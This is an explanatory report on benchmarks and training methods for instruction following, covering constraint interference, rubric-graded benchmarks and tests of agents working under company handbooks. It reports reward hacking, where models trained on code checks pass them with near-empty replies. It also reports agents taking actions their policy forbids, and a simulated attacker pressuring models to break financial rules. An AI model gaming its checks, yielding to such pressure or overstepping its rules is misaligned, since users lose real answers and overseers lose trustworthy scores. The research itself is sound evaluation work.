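Constraints can also make answers worse, even if they require nothing new. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, tested this in four steps:

1. They gave a model a task without constraints and kept the task only if the model solved it.
2. From the correct answer, they derived five constraints that it already met, one each on length, keywords, style, method and structure. If the answer happened to have three sentences, for example, one constraint could be "use three sentences".
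3. They added the five constraints to the task and ran the model again.
4. They checked only whether the new answer was still correct.

SustainScore is the share of tasks that the model still solves. The constraints can't make the task impossible, because the model has already written an answer that meets them all. In a manual check of 200 constraints, 195 matched the original answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest of 21 models, averaging 91.4% across maths, questions that combine several facts, and programming. GPT-4.1 mini met 90.9% of the constraints on IFEval but solved only 50.8% of the programming tasks it had solved before.

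The gap between a score and 100% overstates the harm from the constraints, because any change to the prompt can make a model fail tasks it previously got right. Qi and colleagues measured this effect by rewording maths tasks to the same length as the constrained versions without adding constraints. Six models kept 92.6% to 97.9% of their correct answers on the reworded tasks, compared with 86.5% to 91.3% on the constrained ones. The constraints accounted for a difference of 3 to 8 percentage points, depending on the model.

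In another test on maths tasks, the researchers increased the number of required keywords from 1 to 16. The models met more than 94% of these constraints on average but solved only 84% of the tasks.

Qi and colleagues also found that models focused more on the constraints when they got the task wrong than when they got it right. Li and colleagues, however, found that models attended less to the constraints when reasoning caused a violation. The two findings are compatible because the first concerns wrong answers and the second concerns broken constraints. Both are correlations, so they don't show that attention caused either kind of failure.

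Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, used code to score both compliance with the constraints and the answers. Adding a school maths problem to IFEval prompts lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's compliance from 89.3% to 78.5%. Constraints on the end of the reply were among the worst affected, but some of those replies may have been marked wrong unfairly. If an essay has to end with a set phrase and the model then solves the maths problem, the reply no longer ends with the phrase, although the essay does.

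Adding a format constraint to a single maths problem lowered accuracy from 93.3% to 85.9% for OpenAI's o4-mini and from 94.4% to 83.3% for Llama 3.3 70B. Mittal's headline figure is a much larger fall for o4-mini, from 93% to 27%, but it compares one problem without a constraint to three problems with a constraint, so it combines the effect of the constraint with that of the extra problems. The 27% is also odd because o4-mini scored higher, 53.7%, with five problems.

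### Passing the check without answering

Code checks can pass a reply that follows the constraint but answers the request poorly, the reverse of the error that answer-only grading makes. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, ran leading models on IFBench requests with and without the added constraint. Three model judges rated how well each reply answered the request, on a scale from 1 to 10. Without the constraint, DeepSeek V4 Pro's explanation for one request scored 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passed the code check but scored 2.00 for quality.

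All the models in this comparison answered well without the constraint and worse with it. The largest drops in answer quality were among the models that met the most constraints. This makes it more plausible that some models score low on IFBench because they prioritize a useful reply over an awkward constraint.

The problem gets worse when developers use the same checks in training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several replies to a prompt, a program scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the score measures only part of what the developer wants, the model can learn to raise the score without doing the task, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Yoon and colleagues found signs of it in Ai2's OLMo 3 models. In all three pairs of released versions, the version trained this way met more constraints but gave worse answers. That training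 also covered other tasks, so the constraint checks may not explain the whole difference.

Their own training runs isolate the cause better. They trained Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, each with and without reasoning, and Tülu 3 8B. They rewarded one version of each only for passing code checks and trained another with their remedy, CALIF, using the same data and matched settings. The table gives averages over the five set-ups on IFBench, with quality rated by GPT-5.6 Sol.

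| | Constraint satisfaction (0 to 100) | Answer quality (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| Rewarded for passing checks | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| Trained with CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

Some replies from the second group had almost no content. When one prompt asked for an explanation of a piece of code without repeating any word more than five times, the model replied only "config". Quality fell by an average of 2.05 points on prompts where a model had failed the check before training and passed it afterwards. It also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model had passed both times, so the training made replies worse even where the model already complied.

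### How CALIF changes the reward

CALIF stands for Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following. It starts from Bayes' rule, which splits the probability of a reply, given the request and the constraints, into two factors:

```
p(reply | request, constraints)
    ∝ p(constraints | reply, request) × p(reply | request)
```

The first factor favours replies that meet the constraints, and code checks approximate it. The second is the probability of the reply given only the request. "No. 0 1 2 3 4" would be a very unlikely reply to a request for an explanation, but a reward based only on code checks doesn't account for this.

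CALIF estimates the second factor with the original model, as it was before this training. For each token of a reply, the original model gives a probability based on the request and the tokens so far. The average of the logarithms of these probabilities is the reply's likelihood score, L. It is normally negative, and a score closer to zero means a more predictable reply. The method then works as follows:

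1. Before training, the original model writes one reply to the request with its constraints and one to the request alone.
2. Both replies get a likelihood score based on the request alone. The score of the constrained reply is the lower bound, L₀, and that of the unconstrained reply is the upper bound, L₁.
3. During training, the model writes eight replies to each prompt. Code checks give each reply a score r, the share of constraints it met.
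4. The original model calculates L for each reply, and the reward follows this rule:

```
L below L₀:               reward = r
L between L₀ and L₁:      reward = r + 0.1 if r > 0, otherwise 0
L above L₁:               reward = 0
```

If L₀ happens to be higher than L₁, there is no bonus. The reward is r up to L₁ and zero above it.

Suppose there is one constraint, L₀ is −1.5 and L₁ is −1.0. A bare list of five numbers with L = −5 scores 1. A full explanation with exactly five numbers and L = −1.2 scores 1.1, so training favours it over the bare list. A reply that meets the constraint but keeps repeating one phrase, with L = −0.5, scores 0.

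The upper bound is necessary because repetition is easy to predict. When Yoon and colleagues simply rewarded Qwen3-1.7B for higher likelihood, its average reply grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens and its quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91. Quality also fell, to 2.16, without the lower bound.

A more familiar remedy is to penalize the model more strongly for moving away from the original model. When the penalty was strong enough to keep quality at its original 3.98, constraint satisfaction rose only from 22.22 to 23.00. CALIF reached 28.78 with a quality score of 4.01.

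Another option is to ask a model judge whether the reply does what the user wanted. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) gives a reward only if a reply passes this test as well as every constraint check. Yoon and colleagues tried a milder version, with a bonus for replies that a judge rated above average. For Tülu 3 and the larger Qwen3 model with reasoning, using a stronger model as the judge led to higher quality than CALIF but lower constraint satisfaction. The quality comparison is biased towards the judge, because training and the final evaluation used the same rating prompt. CALIF also takes less compute, since it needs no second model.

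### Limits of the remedy

CALIF raised constraint satisfaction by 7.66 points, less than half the 17.95-point gain from rewarding the checks alone. The reward rule still gives a higher reward to an empty reply that passes than to a good one that narrowly fails. In the example above, the bare list would receive a reward of 1, while a full explanation with six numbers would receive 0.

The largest model in these training runs has 8 billion parameters. Average quality before training was only 4.51 out of 10, so preserving it is a modest achievement, and the method may work differently on a model that starts out much better. The method also relies on the original model answering the plain request well, since that answer sets the upper bound on quality.

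Model judges gave the quality scores, using a prompt that combines helpfulness, accuracy, depth, creativity and conformity to the constraints. Some constraints reduce depth. For example, an explanation that can't use any word more than five times has to be short, so a lower score doesn't always mean the model neglected the answer to satisfy the constraint. The constraint can't explain the low score for "config", though, because CALIF's reply to the same prompt scored 7. The same judge model also compared replies from the two training methods directly, and CALIF won 78.1% of the comparisons, counting ties as half a win.

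### Scoring the task beside the constraints

A benchmark can reduce the blind spot by also scoring the answer's content. LIFT-Bench, the benchmark in *LIFT*, has 784 tasks that ask for a document on a given topic. Most include an outline, with separate constraints for individual sections. In one task about the Ice Hockey World Championships, the history section has to cover the origins of the tournament, use the word "tournament" at least three times, and be in German. Code checks the language and how often the word appears, while a model judge given only that section checks whether it covers the required content.

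Following the outline counts for 10% of the score and everything else for 90%. According to the paper, a reply that meets every formatting rule but contains no meaningful document should score close to zero. But the 90% includes rules checked by code, such as those on language and word count. If half of a task's section constraints are checked by code, a reply that follows the outline and passes all of those checks but covers none of the required content would score 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. The content score is probably too high as well, because the judge accepted 45 of 78 outputs that human annotators had rejected.

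GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 on tasks with an outline and 0.71 on tasks where every constraint applied to the whole reply. The whole-reply tasks had far fewer constraints, and most models still did worse on them when the number of constraints was similar. Conflicts between constraints may explain some of the difference, since the benchmark does not check for them and more constraints apply to the same text in whole-reply tasks.

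The training experiment in *LIFT* supports the findings of Yoon and colleagues. Training Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain, which rewards only code-checked constraints, raised its IFBench score from 27.0% to 43.0%. On a separate set of prompts, its median reply shrank from 114 words to 28.5, and later to 18. Some replies contained little more than the required words.

Training the same model on LIFT-Train, which also rewards content, did not cause this collapse. Its LIFT-Bench score rose from 0.42 to 0.82, but its IFBench score rose by only 0.8 points. Training on a version of LIFT-Train without outlines didn't cause the collapse either, which suggests that the content reward prevented it, rather than the outlines. The topics still differed from those in IFTrain, so the comparison isn't fully controlled.

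### What the experiments establish about cause

Compliance and answer quality can correlate positively or negatively across models. Among the 23 models tested on MathIF, those with more correct answers also met more constraints, but Yoon and colleagues found that, among leading models, those that met the most constraints on IFBench tended to give worse answers. Neither correlation shows how a particular model would change if its user turned on reasoning or its developer changed the reward.

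The experiments answer that question for the models tested. Senthil Kumar changed only the reasoning mode, so differences in training can't explain why compliance improved on some constraints and fell on others. Qi and colleagues used tasks that each model had already solved, so the new failures weren't due to lack of ability. Yoon and colleagues trained the same models on the same data with two different rewards, and the resulting answer quality differed greatly.

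The mechanism behind these effects is less clear, because reasoning also changes the length of the reply. Comparing only replies of similar length leaves out the prompts where reasoning changed the length most, so the 2-point loss that remains is not a reliable estimate of what reasoning does apart from length.

The experiments also show that compliance can improve without making the answer worse. With reasoning, GPT-5.2 gave more references that met the journal rule and more that were fully accurate, while Gemini 3 Flash improved only on the journal rule. CALIF raised constraint satisfaction without lowering average quality. The effect depends on the model, the constraint and the training, so a firm that changes any of these would have to measure compliance and answer quality again on its own tasks. None of these experiments used financial work.

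## Benchmarks graded against experts' rubrics

Some requirements, such as a ban on investment advice, depend on meaning. To check these, several recent benchmarks have specialists write a rubric, and a model judge decides whether the output meets each criterion. The criteria can cover almost anything the specialist can put into words, but they depend on the specialist's view of what the task requires, which may include requirements that were never in the prompt.

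### What a rubric can reach

Surge AI, a company that sells human-written data to AI developers, released ComplexConstraints, a benchmark of this kind, in June 2026. Its prompts contain plain requirements, such as a budget cap, and five types of constraint that are hard to check with code.

| Type | Surge AI's example | What the grader has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | A customer with a balance below a threshold gets an automatic refund, unless the fraud score is too high | Whether both conditions hold for this customer |
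| Negative | A disclosure to the American securities regulator must not reveal anything the company hasn't publicly filed | Whether each statement is already public |
| Multistep | A reimbursement needs the right expense category, exchange rate and daily cap | Whether an early mistake spoiled the later figures |
| Planning | A film schedule has to fit five actors, daylight, travel times and equipment hire | Whether one schedule satisfies every limit at once |
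| Implicit | Restaurant staff with religious dietary restrictions should not prepare pork | That the restriction covers handling the food as well as eating it |

A program could check some of these if the output had a fixed layout. In a spreadsheet with one row per shift, for example, it could easily find any shift that assigns certain employees to pork preparation. But someone first has to realise that the restriction matters and list the employees it affects. Many ComplexConstraints prompts also require memos, emails or letters, which rarely have the same layout twice.

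Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, describe how Surge AI's experts write the criteria. The work goes roughly like this:

1. An expert writes a prompt based on everyday professional work, with a reference response.
2. The expert reads several models' responses and restates what the user wants and why.
3. The expert writes criteria that fit this restatement.
4. The expert grades a response by hand and compares the result with a model judge's verdict. If they disagree because a criterion is ambiguous, the expert rewrites it.
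5. The expert edits the response so that the correct verdict changes, and confirms that the judge's verdict changes too.
6. A second expert reviews the rubric, and a senior reviewer settles any disagreement.

The second step guards against criteria that are too literal. In an example from Surge AI, a user wants the last three characters of each filename to get the file extensions. A criterion that required three characters would reward a reply that fails on extensions of other lengths, such as ".jpeg" and ".c". The better criterion is whether the reply returns everything after the final dot.

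The fourth step catches wording that a judge misreads. One criterion was that a poem should avoid alliteration, and the judge marked "his heart" as a violation. After the expert narrowed the criterion to poetic alliteration (the repetition of stressed opening consonants), the judge's verdicts matched the expert's.

### One prompt and its criteria

In one ComplexConstraints prompt, a team of six has to furnish a new office for £3,000. Everyone except the boss has a £500 cap. Standing desks take priority, one employee has a medical accommodation, and desk plants don't count towards individual budgets. The output has to be a draft email to the boss with prices and totals.

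The benchmark has 30 criteria for this prompt. The six below and the reply are invented to show how such criteria work. The reply allocates £480 to each of four employees, £495 to the fifth, £520 to the boss and £60 to plants, for a total of £2,995.

| Invented criterion | Type | The reply | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The total is at most £3,000 | Explicit | £2,995 | Yes |
| Nobody except the boss costs more than £500, leaving out plants | Conditional | The highest is £495 | Yes |
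| The listed prices add up to the stated total | Multistep | They do | Yes |
| Standing desks come before extras | Planning | Two people have fixed desks, but everyone has a lamp | No |
| The employee with the medical accommodation gets suitable equipment | Implicit | Has the same chair as everyone else | No |
| The output is an email to the boss | Explicit | It is | Yes |

A check on the total alone would pass this reply. The reply meets four of the rubric's six criteria, but it fails the task because ComplexConstraints requires the output to meet every criterion.

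The size of each criterion also affects the score. If an expert split the price list into 24 criteria, one for each item, a reply that priced every item would earn most of the marks even if it ignored the employee's medical needs. Mehta and colleagues therefore aim for the smallest criterion that is still meaningful to the user, such as whether the whole list adds up.

### Scores at release and in December

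The public benchmark has 75 prompts and 1,559 criteria, an average of 20.8 per prompt. When Surge AI announced it, the top scores were under 40%. On the leaderboard of 3 June 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro was first with 40.4%, while GPT-5.5 scored 38.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 34.9%. Two of the 18 models passed no tasks.

A model that scores 40.4% may still meet nearly every criterion. If criteria failed independently, a model that met each one about 96% of the time would pass about 40% of tasks of this length. The scores are also low partly because Surge AI's experts tested prompts on a leading model and adjusted them to reach a target difficulty, though Mehta and colleagues describe the difficulty as a natural result of realistic work. The benchmark therefore doesn't estimate how often a model fails an ordinary office request.

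Scores have risen quickly since June. On Surge AI's *DAYJOB* leaderboard page, Gemini 4 Hydrogen now leads ComplexConstraints with 73.7%, followed by Gemini 4 Neon (72.9%), Gemini 4 Carbon (70.9%) and GPT-6 Astra (70.8%). Surge AI doesn't define the score there, so the comparison with June assumes that it still requires a response to meet every criterion. If it does, and failures are independent, the leading model now meets about 98.5% of criteria. With 75 prompts, the margin of error on each score is about 10 points, which is too wide to rank the top three but much smaller than the rise since June.

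### Training a small model on the criteria

Mehta and colleagues also used expert criteria as a training reward. They wrote another 1,000 prompts, with 10 to 40 criteria each, and trained a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters on about 900 of them. A model judge, GPT-5-mini, decided which criteria each reply met. The general form of their reward is:

```
reward = share of required criteria met
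         + α × share of bonus criteria met
         − β × share of penalty criteria broken
```

For this training they made every criterion required, so the reward was the share of criteria met. A reply that met 28 of 30 criteria earned 0.93, and one that met 15 earned 0.5. However, under this rule a serious violation lowers the reward only slightly. A reply that broke a ban on investment advice but met the other 29 criteria would still earn 0.97. If the ban were a penalty criterion with β set to 0.5, the same reply would earn 0.5.

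| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria met on held-out ComplexConstraints prompts | 57.9% | 73.4% |
| Tasks passed on AdvancedIF | 28.2% | 36.6% |
| Tasks passed on MultiChallenge | 41.1% | 51.2% |
| MultiChallenge tasks on retaining instructions | 23.6% | 45.7% |

The trained model came within half a percentage point of a Qwen3 model about 60 times its size that hadn't received the same training and met 73.9% of the held-out criteria. The models also differed in more than size, since the small one reasons before it answers and the large one is an ordinary instruction-tuned version.

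The held-out result is the weakest evidence of better instruction following, as Surge AI acknowledges, because the same people wrote the test and training prompts. A model could also have learned to produce what the judge scores highly. AdvancedIF and MultiChallenge are better tests. Mehta and colleagues call AdvancedIF independently designed, but Surge AI said in its announcement that it helped Meta build the benchmark. MultiChallenge, a public benchmark of long conversations, is therefore the more independent test.

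In one MultiChallenge conversation, the user first asks for replies of no more than three sentences. Eight turns later, the user asks for full instructions for photographing the Milky Way. The untrained model subtly violated the limit by writing five sentences in all four runs, while the trained model wrote three and still covered the equipment and settings.

All the training prompts were single requests, so the gain on conversations is somewhat surprising. Mehta and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that keeping track of 19 requirements in one prompt (the median in their training set) uses the same skill as remembering a requirement from an earlier turn.

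The results come from a single training run, so another run could give different gains. Mehta and colleagues also did not train a comparison model on the same prompts with criteria written by a language model, so the experiment shows that this training worked but not how much the experts contributed. They manually compared replies from before and after training and found no general decline in quality. However, they did not score quality separately, which is how Yoon and colleagues found that rewarding code checks made answers worse.

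Surge AI employees wrote the paper, and the company has a commercial interest in the result. Sacra's *Human Rubrics Boost RL 13%*, an analysis for investors, describes how the company can sell expert rubrics for both evaluation and training. Surge AI's job advertisement *AI Programs Analyst, Finance Domain* names Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta as partners, and some of these companies have models on the leaderboard. None of this makes the figures wrong, and Surge AI has released the benchmark under an open licence. But a conclusion that expert rubrics are worth their cost is also a reason to buy the company's product, so replication by another group would be more useful than usual.

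### Spreadsheets with the right answers

Besides giving the right answer, a financial model needs formulas that a colleague can follow, and it has to keep working when a date or an interest rate changes. *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) tests both requirements with MBABench-2.0, published in October. In each of its 101 tasks, an agent gets a workbook with instructions, data and questions, and has to build the financial model from scratch.

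The rubric has 129 criteria in 12 categories. Of these, 93 apply to every task and 36 only where relevant, so each workbook is graded on between 105 and 126 criteria. One criterion forbids typing numbers directly into formulas. Another requires a single labelled date cell that controls the whole timeline, so that an analyst can postpone a planned deal by changing only that cell. Fixed rules check 20 criteria, including whether every question has the right answer, and a model judge checks the other 109.

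Every agent also receives a set of house standards written like a firm's internal guidelines. These specify conventions that vary between firms, such as whether costs appear as negative numbers. The agents don't receive the rubric.

To pass, a workbook must have every answer right and must stay within these limits on the other criteria:

| Importance | Criteria | Violations allowed |
|---|---|---|
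| Ultra important | 12 | 1 |
| Highly important | 41 | 2 |
| Important | 52 | 3 |
| Not absolutely crucial | 24 | 2 |

The allowances compensate for the judge's mistakes. The judge wrongly reports a violation for about 1.8% of the criteria that a workbook meets, or about two false alarms in a perfect workbook if all 109 judged criteria apply. If these errors were independent, about 86% of perfect workbooks would fail without the allowances and about 5% would fail with them. But the allowances also let a workbook with several real violations pass, so Poeltl and colleagues treat the pass rate as an upper limit.

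Even so, few workbooks passed. GPT-6 Astra, working through OpenAI's Codex software, ranks first on Snorkel AI's leaderboard with 16 of 101 tasks passed (15.8%). It passed eight through ChatGPT, and Claude Fable 5.1 also passed eight through Claude Code. Each agent had one attempt per task, so luck could explain some of the difference between 16 and eight.

Many of the failed workbooks had the right answers. The most accurate agent answered every question correctly in 59% of the tasks rated medium or harder, and the top agents solved most of the easy ones. Since no agent passed more than 16% of tasks, at least two-fifths of the most accurate agent's workbooks must have had the right numbers but failed on other criteria, and a grader that checked only the answers would have given them full marks.

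The hardest case described in detail requires ten years of daily accounts for a company, a valuation, and answers to 130 questions. Only Fable 5.1, working through Anthropic's Cowork product, answered all 130 correctly. Its workbook still failed because the dates and the ten-year period were hard-coded, and because it stopped working when important inputs changed substantially. These faults violated two ultra important criteria, and the limit was one.

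Poeltl and colleagues also report a weighted score for the share of criteria met, but warn that it can be deceptively high. An agent that returned the original workbook unchanged would score about 50%. Fable 5.1 in Claude Code averaged 86.9 to 90.1, depending on how much reasoning it used, but passed only eight tasks on the leaderboard. The pass rate is therefore the better guide to whether the workbook is usable.

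For workbooks with wrong answers, Poeltl and colleagues identified five causes:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading instructions | 44% | Simple interest, although the task specified the Canadian compound method |
| Lack of professional judgment | 28% | Repaying debt only from cash while an agreed credit line sat unused |
| Delivery and technical failures | 15% | Blank answer cells |
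| Implementation errors | 11% | 45 quarterly loan payments instead of 46 |
| Missing sense checks | 2% | More than 100% of customers using a product |

Misreadings are four times as common in MBABench-2.0 as instruction failures were in the 74 accounting runs that Benchek and colleagues studied. Some of that difference comes from how the two studies label errors. Paying a full monthly salary twice a month counts as a misreading in MBABench-2.0, but could count as a reasoning mistake in the accounting study. Misreading and poor judgment together caused 85% of the failures among the 12 Claude and GPT agents, compared with 52% among the other eight. Better models make fewer mistakes in building the workbook, so a larger share of their remaining errors comes from misunderstanding the request.

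### Criteria taken from professional documents

An expert may leave out a requirement because it seems too obvious to write down. In *FinProBench* (August 2026), Wang, Zhou and colleagues try to recover such requirements from the documents that professionals produce. They collected 1,723 public documents from China's financial industry, such as stock research and credit ratings, covering 57 occupations.

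For each occupation, a language model reads at least 20 documents and lists features of their structure, analysis and conventions. Features that appear in at least 60% of the documents become criteria. For example, brokers' research reports always have a section on risks, even though the request for a report may not mention one. Another criterion is that a report comparing a fund's performance with the market's must divide the difference among its causes, and the parts must add up to within 0.3 percentage points of the total.

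Wang and colleagues compared these criteria with criteria that a language model wrote from the task prompt alone. They measured how many professional standards from a separate group of documents each set covered. Before the test, they grouped the occupations by how common their documents are on the public internet.

| Occupations | From the prompt alone | From professional documents |
|---|---|---|
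| 30 conventional ones, with common types of document | 89.2% | 90.7% |
| 27 specialised ones, with rarer types of document | 78.0% | 99.1% |

The likely reason is that a language model's training data contains many research reports and product descriptions, so the model can supply their conventions without help. The data contains fewer statutory forms and internal documents, and a short prompt doesn't contain the missing conventions. A firm could therefore generate criteria for common kinds of document and save its effort for collecting real examples of unusual ones.

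The test favours the document-based method because both the criteria and the standards came from documents of the same types, so a habit that most authors share would count as a standard in both. No independent practitioner checked whether the standards were real requirements. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and add that public documents may not represent work that stays inside firms.

Their results for human work suggest that some of the criteria describe good practice more than requirements. On 20 tasks, documents by professionals averaged 73.7 points out of 100, and three AI agents averaged between 69.6 and 70.3. The confidence intervals overlap, so the ranking is uncertain. But the published professional documents lost more than a quarter of the points under criteria drawn from other professionals' work. If every criterion were a strict requirement, most of those documents would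 have violated at least one.

### When the request itself breaks a rule

In *Beyond Knowledge to Agency*, Ding, Xiao and colleagues (2026) test 22 models on CNFinBench, which covers a wider range of financial work through 29 kinds of task. Language models drafted 70% of the questions and senior financial experts wrote the rest. Model judges grade the replies with a rubric for each kind of task, so the rubric can treat the form of a reply as part of the task. For instance, if the instruction is to output only a number, judges can deduct marks for an added explanation, even a correct one.

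CNFinBench also has 321 four-turn conversations in which a simulated attacker tries to persuade the model to break financial rules. The attacker sets up a plausible situation, such as an insider's request connected with an audit, and then responds to each refusal with tactics such as false urgency or a claim of authority. Violations rose by an average of 159% in the second round, but that figure is hard to interpret without the starting level.

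In these conversations, a model breaks the rules by doing what the user requests. A grader that looked only at the user's instructions would count a refusal as the violation, so the rubric has to include regulations the user never mentioned and would prefer the model to ignore.

### Cost, disagreement and length

Expert rubrics take a lot of work. MBABench-2.0 took about 2,095 person-hours, or nearly 21 hours per task, and running the agents cost more than $57,000. Reusing criteria can reduce the work. Poeltl and colleagues apply one list to every task, so adding a task only requires deciding which of the 36 conditional criteria are relevant. Wang and colleagues reuse about 65% of their criteria across tasks in the same occupation, and estimate that this cuts the work from about four hours per task to 35 minutes.

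Having a language model write the criteria is even cheaper, but it can lower their quality. Mehta and colleagues cite *RubricBench* (2026), which found that the same judge was about 27 points more accurate with rubrics written by people than with rubrics written by a model. FinProBench's gap for conventional occupations was only 1.5 points, but the two studies measure different things. A rubric can cover the right topics and still lead to wrong verdicts if its wording is vague.

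Experts may also disagree about what a good output has to contain. ComplexConstraints settles these disagreements with a senior reviewer, MBABench-2.0 with house standards, and FinProBench with the 60% threshold. All three methods produce a usable rubric, but none measures how much the experts disagreed. Mehta and colleagues don't report how often the senior reviewer had to intervene. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.76, but this is agreement between model judges applying the same criteria, so it doesn't show that professionals would choose those criteria.

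The accountants in Benchek and colleagues' study almost always agreed, but bookkeeping has unusually settled norms. When two competent analysts would write different criteria, a benchmark could leave those criteria out or accept either approach.

A long list of required content can also reward length. Suppose a rubric has 40 criteria, each giving credit for including a particular point. A two-page note that covers the 30 most important points scores 75%, and a ten-page note that covers 38 scores 95%, although a busy manager might prefer the first. Training on such a rubric could make replies longer, whereas code checks led some models to write almost nothing.

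Rubrics can limit this with criteria that penalise bad content or set a maximum length. FinProBench has a median of 43 criteria per task, of which three are penalties, so most of the score still comes from adding content. One ComplexConstraints prompt requires a memo to the film crew to be two or three paragraphs long. Surge AI looked for replies that had become longer just to raise the judge's score and found no general problem, but it hasn't published reply lengths from before and after training, which would allow a simple check.

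### Whether an unstated norm is an instruction

The hardest objection is that a rubric can include requirements the model never received. In the office example, an expert might add a criterion that the email should not describe the employee's medical condition. Many people would agree, but the prompt doesn't mention privacy, and the boss may already know about the condition. A model that described it would still fail the task.

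There is a good argument for counting such failures, since graders who counted only literal instructions would miss the failures that annoy users most. People who delegate work leave most of their requirements unsaid because they assume the other person understands the job. If a restaurant manager tells a model about an employee's religious restrictions and the model assigns that employee to prepare pork, the manager would reasonably feel that the model had not followed the request.

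The argument against counting lapses of professional judgment as violations is that it leaves no clear limit. Any fault in an output can become a violation if the grader says that a professional would have known better. Instruction following would then mean little more than good work, and a low score wouldn't show whether the model had ignored its instructions or lacked expertise. In MBABench-2.0, violations caused 44% of the failures in accuracy if only misread instructions count, and 72% if lapses of professional judgment count too.

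*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, distinguishes criteria based on explicit instructions, on expectations that users don't state, and on professional standards such as laws. This is a useful start, but unstated expectations vary too much to treat alike. Looking at where each requirement comes from is more practical.

| Source of the requirement | Example | Is breaking it an instruction violation? |
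|---|---|---|
| The prompt or a document supplied with it | House standards say how to show negative numbers | Yes |
| A fact in the prompt | An employee's religious restriction rules out pork preparation | Yes. The fact is there because it should affect the answer |
| The settled meaning of a term | "Group revenue" leaves out sales between the group's own subsidiaries | Yes. The reply gives a different figure from the one requested |
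| A law or regulation outside the prompt | A research note lacks a disclosure that the regulator requires | It is a violation of the regulation, and a benchmark should count it separately |
| Common practice | A report lacks a section that most similar reports have | No, although it may be a weakness |

Under this approach, failing the criterion about the medical condition would count as an instruction violation only if a company privacy policy applied to the task. A benchmark could still include the criterion as a measure of judgment.

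Benchmarks could publish separate scores for explicit and implicit criteria. Mehta and colleagues already label every criterion as one or the other, but they report only a combined pass rate. Their public file includes the prompts and criteria but not the labels, so outside researchers would have to relabel all 1,559 criteria to calculate separate scores.

Researchers could also run each task twice, once as written and once with the implicit requirement added to the prompt. Suppose 40 of 100 replies break the requirement in the first version and 10 break it in the second. Most of the original failures would then come from not inferring the requirement, which a firm could fix by writing it down. The remaining 10 would count as violations under any definition. EnterpriseRAG's uncontrolled comparison of prompts with and without an explicit rule about evidence also suggests that stating a requirement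 reduces violations.

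## Tests of agents working under a company's written rules

A *standing policy* is a written set of rules that governs an agent's work even when the immediate request doesn't repeat them. An agent may fail to apply a rule in the policy, especially if the rule is on page 30 of a manual. An agent with access to a company's files, email and accounts can violate the policy by doing something it forbids, such as sending a document, or by skipping something it requires, such as checking a date, and its final message may not mention the violation.

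A test therefore needs other evidence. It can check the company's systems after the agent finishes to see which emails were sent and which records changed. It can also use the action log, which lists every tool the agent called. Each of the two main studies here relies on one of these.

### How HANDBOOK.md works

*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 65 office tasks in ten fictional companies. Twelve tasks are in finance and accounting, and the rest are in human resources, insurance, logistics and medical billing. The requests are short (a median of 53 words) and ordinary, such as dealing with the day's unread emails according to the handbook. Each handbook is a PDF, Word or HTML file of 20 to 124 pages. The finance handbooks are the shortest, at 21 to 35 pages.

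The agent has 82 tools for working with files, email, workplace chat, a calendar, an issue tracker and an online shop. A typical run takes about 17 steps and 30 tool calls.

Experts wrote ten base handbooks by adapting real policies from their industries. Each task has its own version of a handbook, with changes to rules that matter for the task, such as who may authorise a dismissal or which amounts need a manager's approval. An agent that relies on a remembered version will get the changed rules wrong. τ-bench, an earlier test of agents under a policy, reuses a few pages of rules for every task in a field, so a model could learn them through repetition.

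After each run in HANDBOOK.md, code checks examine the files and the other services. Of the 824 criteria, 592 are for required outcomes and 232 (28%) are for forbidden ones, such as an email that should not have reached an insurer. In several tasks, the right final step is to record a hold, notify someone and leave the requested action undone. Seven of the 65 tasks, including one in finance, have no criteria for forbidden outcomes.

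### Counting what should not have changed

A benchmark author can't list every unwanted thing an agent might do, so many of the checks for forbidden outcomes just count records. In one task, an agent has to schedule exit interviews at a university. It must work out who needs one from the issue tracker and a 41-page handbook, then allow for emailed changes to the procedure and the employees' availability.

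The calendar starts with 283 events and three people need interviews, so it must end with exactly 286. The mailbox must still contain its original seven emails, and the issue tracker its original 17 issues. An agent that schedules all three interviews correctly but also emails the employees fails the task, because the request was only to put the meetings in the calendar.

Panavas and colleagues describe these checks as allowing no change except the three new events, but other changes can leave the total the same. If the agent deletes an old meeting and books one interview twice, the calendar still has 286 events. Moving an existing meeting to make room doesn't change the total either. Comparing every event before and after the run would catch both, but the program would have to ignore details that the calendar updates automatically.

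### Scores since June

Each model ran every task four times, for 260 trials per model, and a trial passed only if it met every criterion. When Surge AI released the benchmark in June 2026, the best score was 21.9%, from Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting. By July, Claude Fable 5 led with 36.2%, or 94 trials, and the best model from another developer, GPT-5.6 Sol, had 23.5%. The top score was still 36.2% in August, according to Surge AI.

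Scores have risen considerably since then. Claude Opus 5.5 now leads the leaderboard in Surge AI's *Benchmarks* with 52.3%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 (47.7%), Claude Fable 5.1 (47.1%) and Grok 4.7 (44%). Grok 4.5 scored 15.8% in July.

The four runs of a task tend to have similar results, so 260 trials provide less information than 260 separate tasks would. The margin of error on a score of 36.2% is about 6 percentage points if the runs are independent and about 12 if all four always agree. The improvement since June is too large to be due to chance, but the order of the top three could be. The benefit of extra reasoning is also uncertain. The highest reasoning setting raised Opus 4.8's score by 3 points, or only eight trials. It did not change GPT-5.5's score, and it lowered the score of GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, by 2.7 points.

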